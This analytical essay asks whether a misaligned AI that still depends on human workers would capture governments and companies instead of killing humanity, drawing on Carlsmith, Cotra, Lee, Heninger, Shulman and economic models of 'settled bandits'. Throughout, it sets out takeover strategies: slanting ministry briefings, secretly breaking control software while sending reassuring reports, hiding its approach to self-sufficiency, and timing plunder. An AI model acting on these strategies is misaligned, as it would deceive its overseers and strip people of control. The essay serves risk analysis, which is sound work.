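# Would an AI that still needs people seize institutions instead of destroying humanity?

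## What it means for an AI to take over while it still needs people

An AI takeover occurs when artificial intelligence systems gain effective control over the world's main decisions against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. Researchers mostly have in mind a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. In late 2026, such a system would still depend on people. It would run on chips in data centres powered by a grid, and it would need operators in power station control rooms, engineers in Taiwan's chip factories, and crews to replace failed servers and repair cut cables. If those people stopped working, the AI would eventually stop too. An AI that wanted control would therefore have a reason to keep them working, and it might do better to take over the governments and companies that already direct them than to attack humanity. Nobody has settled whether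 an AI would reason this way, or whether it would stick to this approach once robots could do the work.

Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an AI that can make plans, and that understands how power over people would affect those plans, has an incentive to gain and keep power because power helps it pursue its objectives.

### Takeover, killing and extinction

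People discussing AI risk often conflate three outcomes: AI systems take control, AI systems kill a great many people, and humanity dies out. Each could happen without at least one of the others. An AI might take control without bloodshed. It might release an engineered virus and kill millions, but fail to take control because the survivors shut it down. It might take control and kill on a large scale while sparing the workers it needs. Humanity could also die out without leaving an AI in control, if the machines the AI runs on then fail because nobody is left to maintain them.

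One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. Another is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. People who are alive, fed and employed still count as disempowered if they have no say over what happens and no way to get it back. Neither premise specifies how many people would die in the process, which is a separate and much more uncertain estimate.

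### How an AI could capture a ministry

Institutional capture means gaining control of the decisions of a government, firm or utility while it keeps its name, staff and daily functions. For example, an energy ministry might license power stations and decide which customers the grid connects first. Its officials have an AI system read the applications, then forecast demand, and later write the first drafts of rulings. The drafts are good, and after a year or two the officials stop checking the forecasts, partly because the people who knew how to make them have moved to other jobs. If the system is misaligned and wants more computing power under its own influence, it can leave an awkward option out of a briefing, overstate the risk of a delay, or rank the applicants so that certain data centres come first. The minister signs the ruling, then inspectors visit the sites and electricians connect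 the cables, all following what looks like an ordinary ministry decision but was in effect made by the AI.

A lobbyist for a data-centre company might seek and win the same ruling, but the minister knows who is asking, rival companies argue the other side, and she can refuse. In the captured ministry, she sees no one asking for anything, and the system has left out the objection she would need to hear.

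Ordinary automation is harder to tell apart from capture, and the two could look identical for years to people working inside a ministry. Whether the AI system is well-behaved or has captured the ministry, it reads, forecasts and drafts, and officials sign most of what it produces. The differences are the aim behind the drafts and whether officials can still get a different answer when they want one. One test is whether the queue changes and stays changed when the minister orders hospitals to the front of it. Another is whether her staff can do the job if she switches the system off for a month.

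An open attack is an attempt to take power by visible force, up to killing most or all people. It leaves far less doubt about what is happening than the capture of an institution does, because the power goes out or people die. It also puts the AI's supply of labour at risk, because staff who know they are under attack may stop cooperating. When an AI captures an institution, staff such as inspectors and electricians carry out its decisions without having to know where the orders came from.

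### When an AI could do without people

A dependent AI is one that would eventually stop working if people stopped supplying power, chips, repairs and other physical work. How soon depends on what they stop supplying. A data centre cut off from the grid shuts down once its backup fuel runs out, while one that gets no new chips might run for years with less and less working hardware.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gives the most careful definition of the opposite condition, in which AIs no longer need people, in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026). The definition covers a population of AIs together with its chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and repair that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead. Just to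 stay switched on, the AIs would have to run swarms of robots to maintain power lines and buildings. Growth would at first come from more efficient software, which lets more copies run on the same hardware. After that, the AIs would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants, all while coping with shortages, their own pollution and occasional geomagnetic storms.

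Capability alone does not meet this definition. An AI that could run a power plant through robots still depends on people if people run the plants and few of the robots exist. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as fast as they can, with regulation and habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years. She also expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and it is unclear how replaceable they are.

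In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that farming output would fall to zero without people, even with tractors, and that the same is true of every other major sector. She calls the point at which machines alone can produce anything at all "adequacy". She thinks AI research may be close to that point, or conceivably past it already. She expects the production of AI, which includes everything from chip-making equipment to power stations, to reach it later, after AIs have learned the physical skills and factories have built enough machines for them to operate. If she is right about the order, AI systems will for a time be able to improve themselves with little help but unable to do physical work such as replacing a blown transformer.

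Capture becomes a serious possibility while AI still needs people, and Cotra concedes this. She chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because AIs would need it before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. But she allows that AI systems might take over the world and keep robust control of it "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". She adds that AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack. Capture would then be a step towards no longer needing people, which is much less comforting than capture as a stable arrangement.

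### Cotra and Lee on the date

People disagree about how long AI will depend on humans. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

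Cotra's main reason is that robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies, and AI companies are improving the brains fastest. She expects firms to automate chip production because chips are scarce and the profits are large. She expects the resulting systems to handle surprises by reading the textbooks, trying something and learning from the failure. Lee's main reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people who work with software expect. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's simple wheeled delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't, though the company has grown. Even with a humanoid prototype as good as a person, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion affordable machines. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not economical. He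 also doubts that textbooks contain enough of what the systems would need to know. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra envisions a second route that skips humanoid robots, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks the machines could take decades to develop.

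Cotra and Lee's points of agreement matter more to the prospect of capture than their dates do. Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, an AI population that lives off unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI tells them. Lee thought such a society would become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he doubted that people would put up with it and hoped they wouldn't. They disagreed about how many people the AIs would need. Cotra could imagine thousands working alongside millions of robots, while Lee thought it would be perhaps tens of millions, because someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, for example, when the machine there jams. For the present, Cotra's guess is also tens of millions, and Lee agreed.

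The number of people an AI still needs affects how it could take over. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. If it needs tens of millions, it could hardly threaten or bribe them one at a time, and the obvious way to direct them is through existing payrolls, contracts and laws.

### Robots at the end of 2026

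Robots improved quickly during 2026 but still cannot do most of this work. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots were delivering food and picking warehouse goods commercially, while most assembly and household work remained in the lab, typically at a third to a tenth of human speed. By November, general-purpose language models were controlling robots with some success. In a simulation reported in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes and no laundry into the washing machine. On real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task, according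 to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, calculates that this completion rate would reach about nine in ten within a year if the pace since September held, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models sorted car parts with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

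Some of the recent evidence favours Cotra on brains and bodies. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, according to another Chinese report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The model's average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Both models did the same tasks, so the better model probably explains most of the gain. Touch may also matter less than Lee supposes. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected putting a key in a lock to require force sensing, but robots using only vision managed it.

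However, success on short tasks does little to resolve Lee's worries about repair and quantity. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, similarly argues that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but millions of humanoid robots would take years to produce even after someone perfected the design. An AI that tried to take over in the next few years would very probably still depend on people, and if Lee is right, so would one that tried in the early 2040s.

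### Three questions for every case

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep a workforce alive and working, but it could do that with labour camps instead of by seizing institutions. The reason also weakens as robots take over more jobs. Whether needing people favours seizing institutions depends largely on how many people the AI needs, for how long, and whether it could get their work more easily another way.

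An energy ministry captured by an AI might still publish its rulings on time. Any signs of trouble would be in the pattern of its decisions, or in what happened when an official tried to reverse one.

People might be able to undo a takeover by an AI that still needs them, because they could refuse to do the work it depends on. They would not have this leverage over a self-sufficient AI. To use it, they would have to know that something was wrong and agree on what to do, and the regulators, courts and police they would normally turn to might be taking their decisions from the same AI. The point of no return, after which people could no longer regain control, may come well before they notice that they have lost it.

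## The argument that killing everyone would also end the AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known description of AI destroying humanity. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Some people inside AI companies still take this outcome seriously. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's head of alignment put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

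Yudkowsky's example uses nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. These machines spread through the atmosphere into people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

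### Heninger's reply

Jeffrey Heninger made this argument in a May 2023 post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. "TAI" is short for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. He starts from the point that both sides can lose a conflict, so a plan that defeats humanity doesn't necessarily let the AI win.

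The AI needs people to keep the power grid running and to replace the graphics processors it runs on, which last about five to seven years. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each stage of making new ones. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten and learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. The AI would lose all of this if everybody died tomorrow, so Heninger argues that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI".

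An AI that somehow kept a few power plants running with robots would have years to learn how to make chips before its processors wore out. If it cared only about the next three or four years, the eventual loss of its chips would not deter it.

Heninger's reply does not quite address Yudkowsky's claim. Yudkowsky says that a powerful enough AI would find it easy to become independent of human infrastructure, and that everyone would die suddenly only after it had done so. Heninger asks what would happen if everyone died suddenly in something like today's society. A reader on the forum LessWrong made this objection to the post, arguing that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant has presumably already made sure it can manage without people.

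Much therefore depends on whether a shortcut like nanotechnology exists. *One does not simply replace the humans*, another reply to Yudkowsky, argues that each microscopic machine would have far too little computing power to run the AI. The AI would still be running in data centres while its new factory grew, and people would notice the factory and attack it. One commenter thought the machines might spread too fast to stop. Nobody has built anything like them, so the disagreement is mostly about how far intelligence alone can speed up engineering. Without the shortcut, the AI has to replace power stations and chip factories the slow way, and Heninger's argument applies almost fully.

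### Four objections

Heninger accepts that an AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, but he thinks it could not be confident of this until it had tried, so killing everyone first would stake its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still can't do a chip engineer's job. This is a good answer if the AI has reason to doubt itself, but it is weaker for the kind of AI that Yudkowsky has in mind, which would learn from far less evidence than people need. Readers of the post also suggested that an AI might find a simpler way to make its hardware, or start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest.

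The AI could also practise first. Heninger replies that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. This is the least convincing of his answers, because the AI could practise openly in the factories that Cotra expects chip makers to automate anyway. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a coalition of hostile AIs that persuades a company to let it build "helpful" robots and automate the economy with them, which many people support because the robots are profitable and impressive.

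A third possibility is that the AI enslaves or persuades people with the right skills until it has learned those skills itself. Heninger thinks this is possible, but that winning over everyone it needs, in many countries, would be much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. That is true if the AI has to approach people one by one, but not if it can work through the managers and ministers who already direct them. This objection also no longer involves killing everyone, and the scenario it describes is close to institutional capture.

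Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that people expect AI to seize power because they expect it to have long-term goals, and it can hardly pursue those goals if it no longer exists. Without long-term goals, it would have less reason to kill everyone. This answer applies to an AI that calculates well, but not to one that is malicious or makes a mistake. One reader imagined an AI that plays the part of a villain without thinking it through. It seizes computing power and electricity, does terrible damage, and later finds that nobody is left to maintain it.

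Such blunders matter more if robots develop slowly. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. Anyone who accepts that estimate, and also thinks AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, must think that in some of those cases the AI would destroy itself too.

### What a careful AI could do instead

Heninger's argument rules out at most one plan, in which a competent AI with long-term goals kills everyone before it can manage without people. The AI could still kill some people and spare the ones it needs. It could also trade honestly, capture institutions, or behave well and wait.

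*One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI gains more from cooperating with people than from fighting them, because people will do physical work for money or for a cause, and an AI can offer both. Commenters worried that the AI might only be waiting until it no longer needed people. One agreed that even an unfriendly AI would cooperate, but thought it would keep asking itself, "am I now self-sufficient enough to stop holding myself back". If so, its cooperation today would not be evidence about what happens later.

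*But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons why an AI would turn on people once it no longer needed them. It could use the energy and materials in the living world, including us, and people who had built one superintelligent AI might build another that could threaten it. An AI that still needed people would also have reason to worry about a rival, but it could deal with that threat by gaining control of the AI companies and their regulators, without killing anybody.

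### Turchin's three steps

Alexei Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, describes an AI that seizes a government as the first step in a plan to kill. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he imagines a world with no nanotechnology and no vastly superhuman AI. The AI first takes power in one country, perhaps by advising a puppet candidate who wins an election or by staging a military coup. It rules in secret through people while robots build more robots, partly underground. Then it attacks other countries with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones, and kills most of humanity.

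The AI starts with one country because methods that work in a dictatorship may not work in a democracy, and it would struggle to take over many governments at once. Other AIs might use the delay to take over countries of their own. The AI is most vulnerable while it is building robots. If other governments notice, they can attack before it has finished, and air strikes, sabotage or power cuts could disable its few data centres.

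Turchin thinks building the robots might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That looks far too short, because he also says the new infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and on Lee's view the robots alone would take a decade or more. An economy that large would be hard to hide for one year, let alone ten, and the AI would need its captured government the whole time. Turchin mentions that an AI could also rule the world by enslaving people, without robots or mass killing, in which case it might never go beyond the first step.

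### Shulman's machines that rebuild industry

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought in detail about how a takeover might work, also expects AIs to let people do the building if they can. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he describes AIs that have secretly broken the software meant to control them. People keep getting reassuring reports and go on building factories, computers and robots. The takeover may become obvious only when somebody gives an order to a largely automated army and nothing happens. People could have lost control long before, when the AIs took over the servers they were running on.

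Some AIs might not wait, either because they expect a newer model to replace them or because they fear being discovered. Shulman thinks the supply chain would then constrain them, because large data centres are easy to find and attack. But he thinks it would protect people mainly at an earlier stage, when governments could use it to regulate AI development before any takeover attempt.

Shulman also describes an exception to Heninger's argument. AIs would not have to automate the whole economy if they had what he calls a "seed", a compact set of machines able to regrow industry. A remote site might hold enough equipment to make tools, which make better tools, and so on. The site could be much less efficient than today's specialised factories, as long as it made parts faster than they wore out. With a few such sites, the AIs could start a nuclear war or release a pandemic and rebuild afterwards.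 They might not mind losing most of their copies, because training constantly creates and deletes copies and so probably does not favour AIs that care about each copy's survival.

Shulman calls this "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology, the seed would have to be very large. If the technology for a small seed were developed, it would let an AI do without people much sooner than Cotra's or Lee's forecasts about ordinary robots and factories suggest, and the seed would be easier to hide than a second world economy.

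### When an attack beats capture

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries to kill everyone, but then only a 10% chance of surviving without the people who supplied it. Its chance of lasting control is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Suppose also that capturing the main governments and companies would give it a 30% chance of lasting control. If it values both kinds of control equally, it does better with capture, even though capture is much more likely to fail at the start.

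Let *s* be the AI's chance of surviving alone. The attack is better when 0.9 × *s* is greater than 0.3, which means *s* must be above one third. The AI could therefore prefer the attack without being sure that it could manage without people, since a 40% chance of surviving alone would be enough.

The threshold changes if the AI values the two outcomes differently. If a war would leave it with a ruined world worth half as much to it as an intact one, *s* would have to exceed two thirds. If the captured world is instead worth half as much, perhaps because people use up resources the AI wants, *s* only has to exceed one sixth. The chance of killing everyone and *s* may also be linked. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would both kill people and replace them, so an AI that had them could have a high chance of doing both. With an engineered virus, the chance of killing everyone could be high while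 *s* stayed close to zero.

The calculation would change again if the AI captured the main institutions. If it had a 0.8 chance of keeping them, killing everyone would improve its prospects only if *s* were above about 0.89. If that chance were 0.4, the threshold would drop to about 0.44. So an AI that expected to lose power might turn to killing earlier than one that expected to keep it, and people who had discovered the capture and begun to resist could be in more danger than before.

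### Why a difficult takeover involves trade-offs

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues more generally that an AI would not necessarily try to take over just because power would be useful to it. It would also have to prefer its best plan for taking over to its best alternative. That depends on how likely the plan is to succeed, how much the AI wants what it would win, how much it dislikes what the plan would require, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it did not try.

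In a 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith describes an employee who might hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal, and live on the run under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, minds stealing, fears getting caught, and likes her job.

If an AI could take over easily and in many different ways, most of these considerations would no longer matter. It could ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it didn't mind using, so even a slight preference for being in charge might be enough. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if progress were very fast. But an AI that depends on people could find it easy to kill them and still find it hard to take over, because it would have to keep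 running afterwards. In an earlier version, Carlsmith also says that somebody who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom might not want it if the only way to get it were to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland.

Capture may have other attractions for an AI. Developers train AI systems hard against helping to kill people, but drafting a slanted briefing is close to the work these systems do every day. If somebody notices the slant, it may pass for an error, and the AI may get another chance. However, capture could take years, so an AI that cared only about results this month would have little use for it.

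The AI could also keep doing honest work. In the illustration, if lasting control is worth 1 to the AI, honest work 0.2 and failure 0, a capture attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3, so the AI prefers it to honest work. But if the AI values failure at −0.2, the attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the AI does better to keep working.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 post, thinks that honest options could often be an AI's best choice. It could ask for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a great deal of whatever it wanted. He adds that war is wasteful and risky, and that other AIs would have reasons to resist an AI that tried to conquer the world. Another commenter expects the honest option to be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. He thinks that if people tried to make cooperation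 its best choice, the AI would look for plans that seemed harmless but shifted power in its favour.

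## An economic model of an AI that lives off human output

An AI that had captured the main governments and companies would still have to choose between taking everything from the people who worked for it at once and taking a share each year, leaving them enough to carry on. Economists have studied the same choice in human rulers, and one of them has applied the theory to a superintelligent AI. In his model, an AI with no rivals keeps people productive if it cares enough about the future, though this result depends on the AI continuing to need them.

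### Olson's settled bandit

The economist Mancur Olson set out the theory in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He thought of it while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who ruled part of China in the 1920s. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roaming bandits he fought.

Olson's explanation starts with a bandit who is only passing through and so has no reason to leave anything behind. Villagers who expect more bandits have little reason to plant crops or save. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take from every harvest. Over the years he gets more by taking only part of each crop, because the villagers then have a reason to plant the next one. He also has a reason to stop anyone from killing or injuring them, since they produce his income. He may even pay for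 roads. If he collects a third of any rise in income, he gains from spending a dollar if it raises total income by more than three dollars. Olson calls this stake in everybody's output an "encompassing interest".

The settled bandit acts out of self-interest, and Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The bandit raises taxes until a further rise would discourage enough work to reduce his revenue. His restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. If he has no reason to care about future output, he behaves like a passing bandit.

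Tyler Cowen, another economist, was not fully convinced, objecting in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats rulers as something like profit-maximisers. He cited Stalin and Mao as settled bandits who do not fit that description. An AI trained to maximise something might fit Olson's theory better than Stalin did, but it would also have to judge correctly how people would respond to plunder.

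### Thompson's AI without rivals

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, extended Olson's reasoning to AI in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to maximize paperclip production, which requires zinc that people own. In the case most like a completed takeover, a single AI is so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival.

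Such an AI might be better than people at producing zinc and still want them to do it. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI does better to leave the zinc to people and take some of what they make, because it can then use its computing power for harder problems that only it can solve.

In each period, which could be a year, the AI can buy zinc at the market price, take everything, or tax. Taxing here means taking part of the output and giving nothing in return. There are four possible gains:

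- *S* is what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets in each period when it taxes.
- *s* is what it can take in each period after it has plundered, when people have less reason, or less equipment, to produce.
- *E* is what it gets in each period from honest trade.

Thompson assumes that *S* is the largest, followed by *T*, *s* and *E*. Taxing always brings in more than trading, so the AI never trades. It chooses between taxing forever and plundering now, then living on what remains.

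The comparison depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the AI values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, ten tonnes of zinc next year are worth nine tonnes today, and ten tonnes the year after are worth 8.1. The value of taxing for ever is

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ).

The value of plundering now is

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

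The AI taxes if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose the AI puts off plundering by one period. It gives up *S* − *T* today because it only taxes. Next period it can take *S* instead of the *s* that plundering would have left. Waiting is worthwhile if δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where δ is the discount factor.

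Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values taxing at 60 and plundering at 28, so it taxes. An AI with a δ of 0.2 values taxing at 7.5 and plundering at 10.5, so it plunders.

Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would probably be patient enough to tax humans, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But a backup is only useful to an AI if somebody keeps running it. Shulman worries about AIs that expect a newer model to replace them, and these could have very short time horizons.

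The threshold also depends heavily on the other numbers. If machines could do much of the work after a plunder, so that *s* were 5 instead of 2, the threshold for δ would rise to 0.8. If *s* were as large as *T*, the AI would always plunder. If the AI killed everyone and there was nothing left to take, *s* would be 0 and the threshold would fall to 0.4, because killing the workforce would leave this AI worse off than robbing it.

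Thompson's AI taxes openly. An AI that ruled secretly through a captured energy ministry would collect its tax as grid connections and construction work, and might have to keep the amount small to avoid notice. If that limited *T* to 3, δ would have to be at least 0.875 for the AI to prefer taxing. A hidden ruler would therefore need to be much more patient than an open one, unless hiding also made its rule last longer.

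People under such an AI might not live well. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. In his model, the AI therefore has a reason to keep people working, but no reason to control them through government ministries rather than labour camps. It would have one if it could extract more from people who think they are free, which is plausible for chip engineers but isn't part of the model.

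### Sanctions, rivals and credit

People do better in Thompson's other cases. If they can still punish theft, for example by cutting the AI's electricity or computing power, the AI trades honestly as long as punishing it hurts them less than putting up with the theft. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals elsewhere, people can move some of their production to a rival. The AI then takes less to stop them leaving, provided it meets the same condition for patience as in the taxing case. In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People can then produce just enough to live on, so that there is little to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. A fairly patient AI accepts. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor move production to a rival.

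### Why short-sightedness could backfire

Some safety researchers have proposed making AIs short-sighted, because an AI that cares little about the future has less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson thinks this could backfire, because in his model a short-sighted AI (one with a low δ) takes everything it can reach.

The model in Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, people still control an AI that earns the same reward in every period until they switch it off, which has a fixed probability *p* in each period. The AI can also seize power, which always works. It gives up one period's reward to do so, plus any damage from the fight, but then runs safely forever. With no damage, it seizes power if its discount factor is above (1 − √*p*) / (1 − *p*), which is about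 0.91 if the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. A more patient AI is more dangerous because it will accept more damage to remove the risk of shutdown. With the same 1% chance and a discount factor of 0.99, it would accept damage worth nearly 49 periods of reward.

The two results are compatible because Saklakov asks whether an AI would seize power, and Thompson asks what it would do afterwards. Suppose *p* is 1% and Thompson's gains are 10, 6 and 2. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would seize power and then tax people. With a factor of 0.7, it would leave people in charge, but would tax them if it came to power anyway. With a factor of 0.3, it would also leave them in charge, but would plunder them if they handed it power.

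Making AIs short-sighted would therefore be most dangerous if people gave them control, or if they could seize a large prize immediately. Saklakov's AI has no such prize, because it earns no more after taking over than before. Thompson's AI would get 10 at once, which would tempt even an AI that cared only about today. Short-sightedness still looks protective where a takeover needs years of preparation, as capturing a government might.

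### When the AI expects to stop needing people

The most important weakness of Thompson's model is that it runs forever and treats human output as equally valuable in every period. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, and even Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Thompson discusses self-sufficient AI only in his conclusion, where he suggests that it would have little reason to steal from people, and that people might be able to pay it to limit any harm it did them, such as pollution.

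Olson's ruler who expects a short reign suggests how to add an end date to the model. Suppose the AI needs people for *N* periods, including the present one. Suppose also that what it gains afterwards is the same whether it has taxed or plundered them. The later periods then cancel out, and the AI prefers taxing throughout to plundering now only if

(*T* − *s*)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(*N*−1)) ≥ *S* − *T*.

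The left side is what taxing adds in the remaining periods, and the right side is the extra gain from plundering today. With gains of 10, 6 and 2, both *T* − *s* and *S* − *T* are 4, so the powers of δ must add up to at least 1 for the AI to tax. If *N* has no limit, the threshold for δ is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.54 when *N* is 4 and to 0.62 when *N* is 3. When *N* is 2, δ would have to be 1, so any AI that valued the future even slightly less than the present would plunder now. When *N* is 1, there are no later periods to tax, so every AI plunders.

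This model makes the AI choose once and stick to its choice, but a ruler could tax for a while and plunder later. Take an AI with a δ of 0.9 that will need people for three periods. Plundering now is worth 13.4 to it and taxing throughout is worth 16.3. Its best option is to tax twice and then plunder, which is worth 19.5. With the option to switch, an AI needs a δ of only 0.5 to start by taxing. But it always takes everything in the last period in which it needs people, so years of mild rule would be poor evidence about how that rule would end.

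If people knew when the AI would stop needing them, they would have little reason to produce much in the last period before that date. The AI would then gain nothing by showing restraint in the period before, so it would plunder in that period instead. People could foresee that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. An AI that wanted to live off human output would therefore have a strong reason to hide how close it was to managing without people.

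The AI probably won't know the date either, which makes sudden plunder less likely. Suppose it thinks there is a fixed chance each year that its need for people will end by the following year. With a δ of 0.95 and the same gains, it keeps taxing unless that chance is above about 47%. Cotra's forecast, spread evenly over ten years, comes to roughly 7% a year, and Lee's is much lower. So on either forecast, a patient AI that took power soon would have good reason to keep people producing for now. Its estimate of that chance would rise as it saw robots take over the remaining jobs.

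The AI might also need those people to build the robots. If plundering them would delay its independence, taxing them is more attractive than it looks from these numbers, but only because it would let the AI become independent sooner.

### When it needs people less and less

An AI's dependence on people might fade gradually instead of ending on one date. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this with θ, the fraction of its full productivity that an AI could keep without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most 1 − θ of all resources, because that is all their cooperation is worth to it.

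Suppose people need 10% of resources to keep working and 20% to be as well off as they were before AI. When θ is 0.7, the AI would be willing to give them up to 30%, so it would accept a deal that gave them 20%. When θ is 0.85, it would give them at most 15%. It would still provide the 10% that keeps them working, but they would be poorer than before AI existed. An AI with enough bargaining power would give them only that 10% even if it depended on them completely, unless they could do better by refusing to deal with it. Comparative advantage explains why people add something to what the AI produces, but it doesn't guarantee that they add more than the share they need.

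Mohseni also finds that the outcome depends on which people the AI needs. If several similar groups can supply what it needs, they have to undercut each other, and none gets more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere does much better. The engineers who can run an advanced chip factory might keep their leverage for years after warehouse workers had lost theirs. The warehouse workers would then be protected only if the engineers used their own leverage to help them.

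Thompson suggests that the AI might promise to treat people well later by binding itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, because people would produce more if they trusted it. Olson doubts that an absolute ruler can make such a promise credible, since no judge can overrule him. Mohseni shows how this lack of trust could lead people to stop AI development even when both sides would gain from continuing it, because people would expect the AI to demand better terms once it was stronger. He thinks an arrangement that binds the AI would have to be in place while people can still refuse to continue.

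### Resistance and competing AIs

Once one AI rules without rivals in Thompson's model, people make no choices. They work less after a plunder, but they can't strike, sabotage a substation or switch the AI off. Suppose instead that they might end its rule in any period, whether it has been taxing or plundering. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a 10% chance of losing power, the AI values next period's gains at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of today's. This is above 0.5, so it keeps taxing. If the chance is 50%, the figure falls to 0.45 and it plunders. Resistance that threatens the AI's rule without ending it could therefore leave people worse off.

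The effect is different if people resist only when the AI plunders. If they stopped all work after a plunder, *s* would fall to 0, and the AI would tax rather than plunder even with a δ as low as 0.4. For people who can't remove the AI, a believable threat to stop work if it plunders is more useful than constant sabotage. But they would have to know that the AI was ruling them, and an AI that ruled in secret would try to keep them from finding out.

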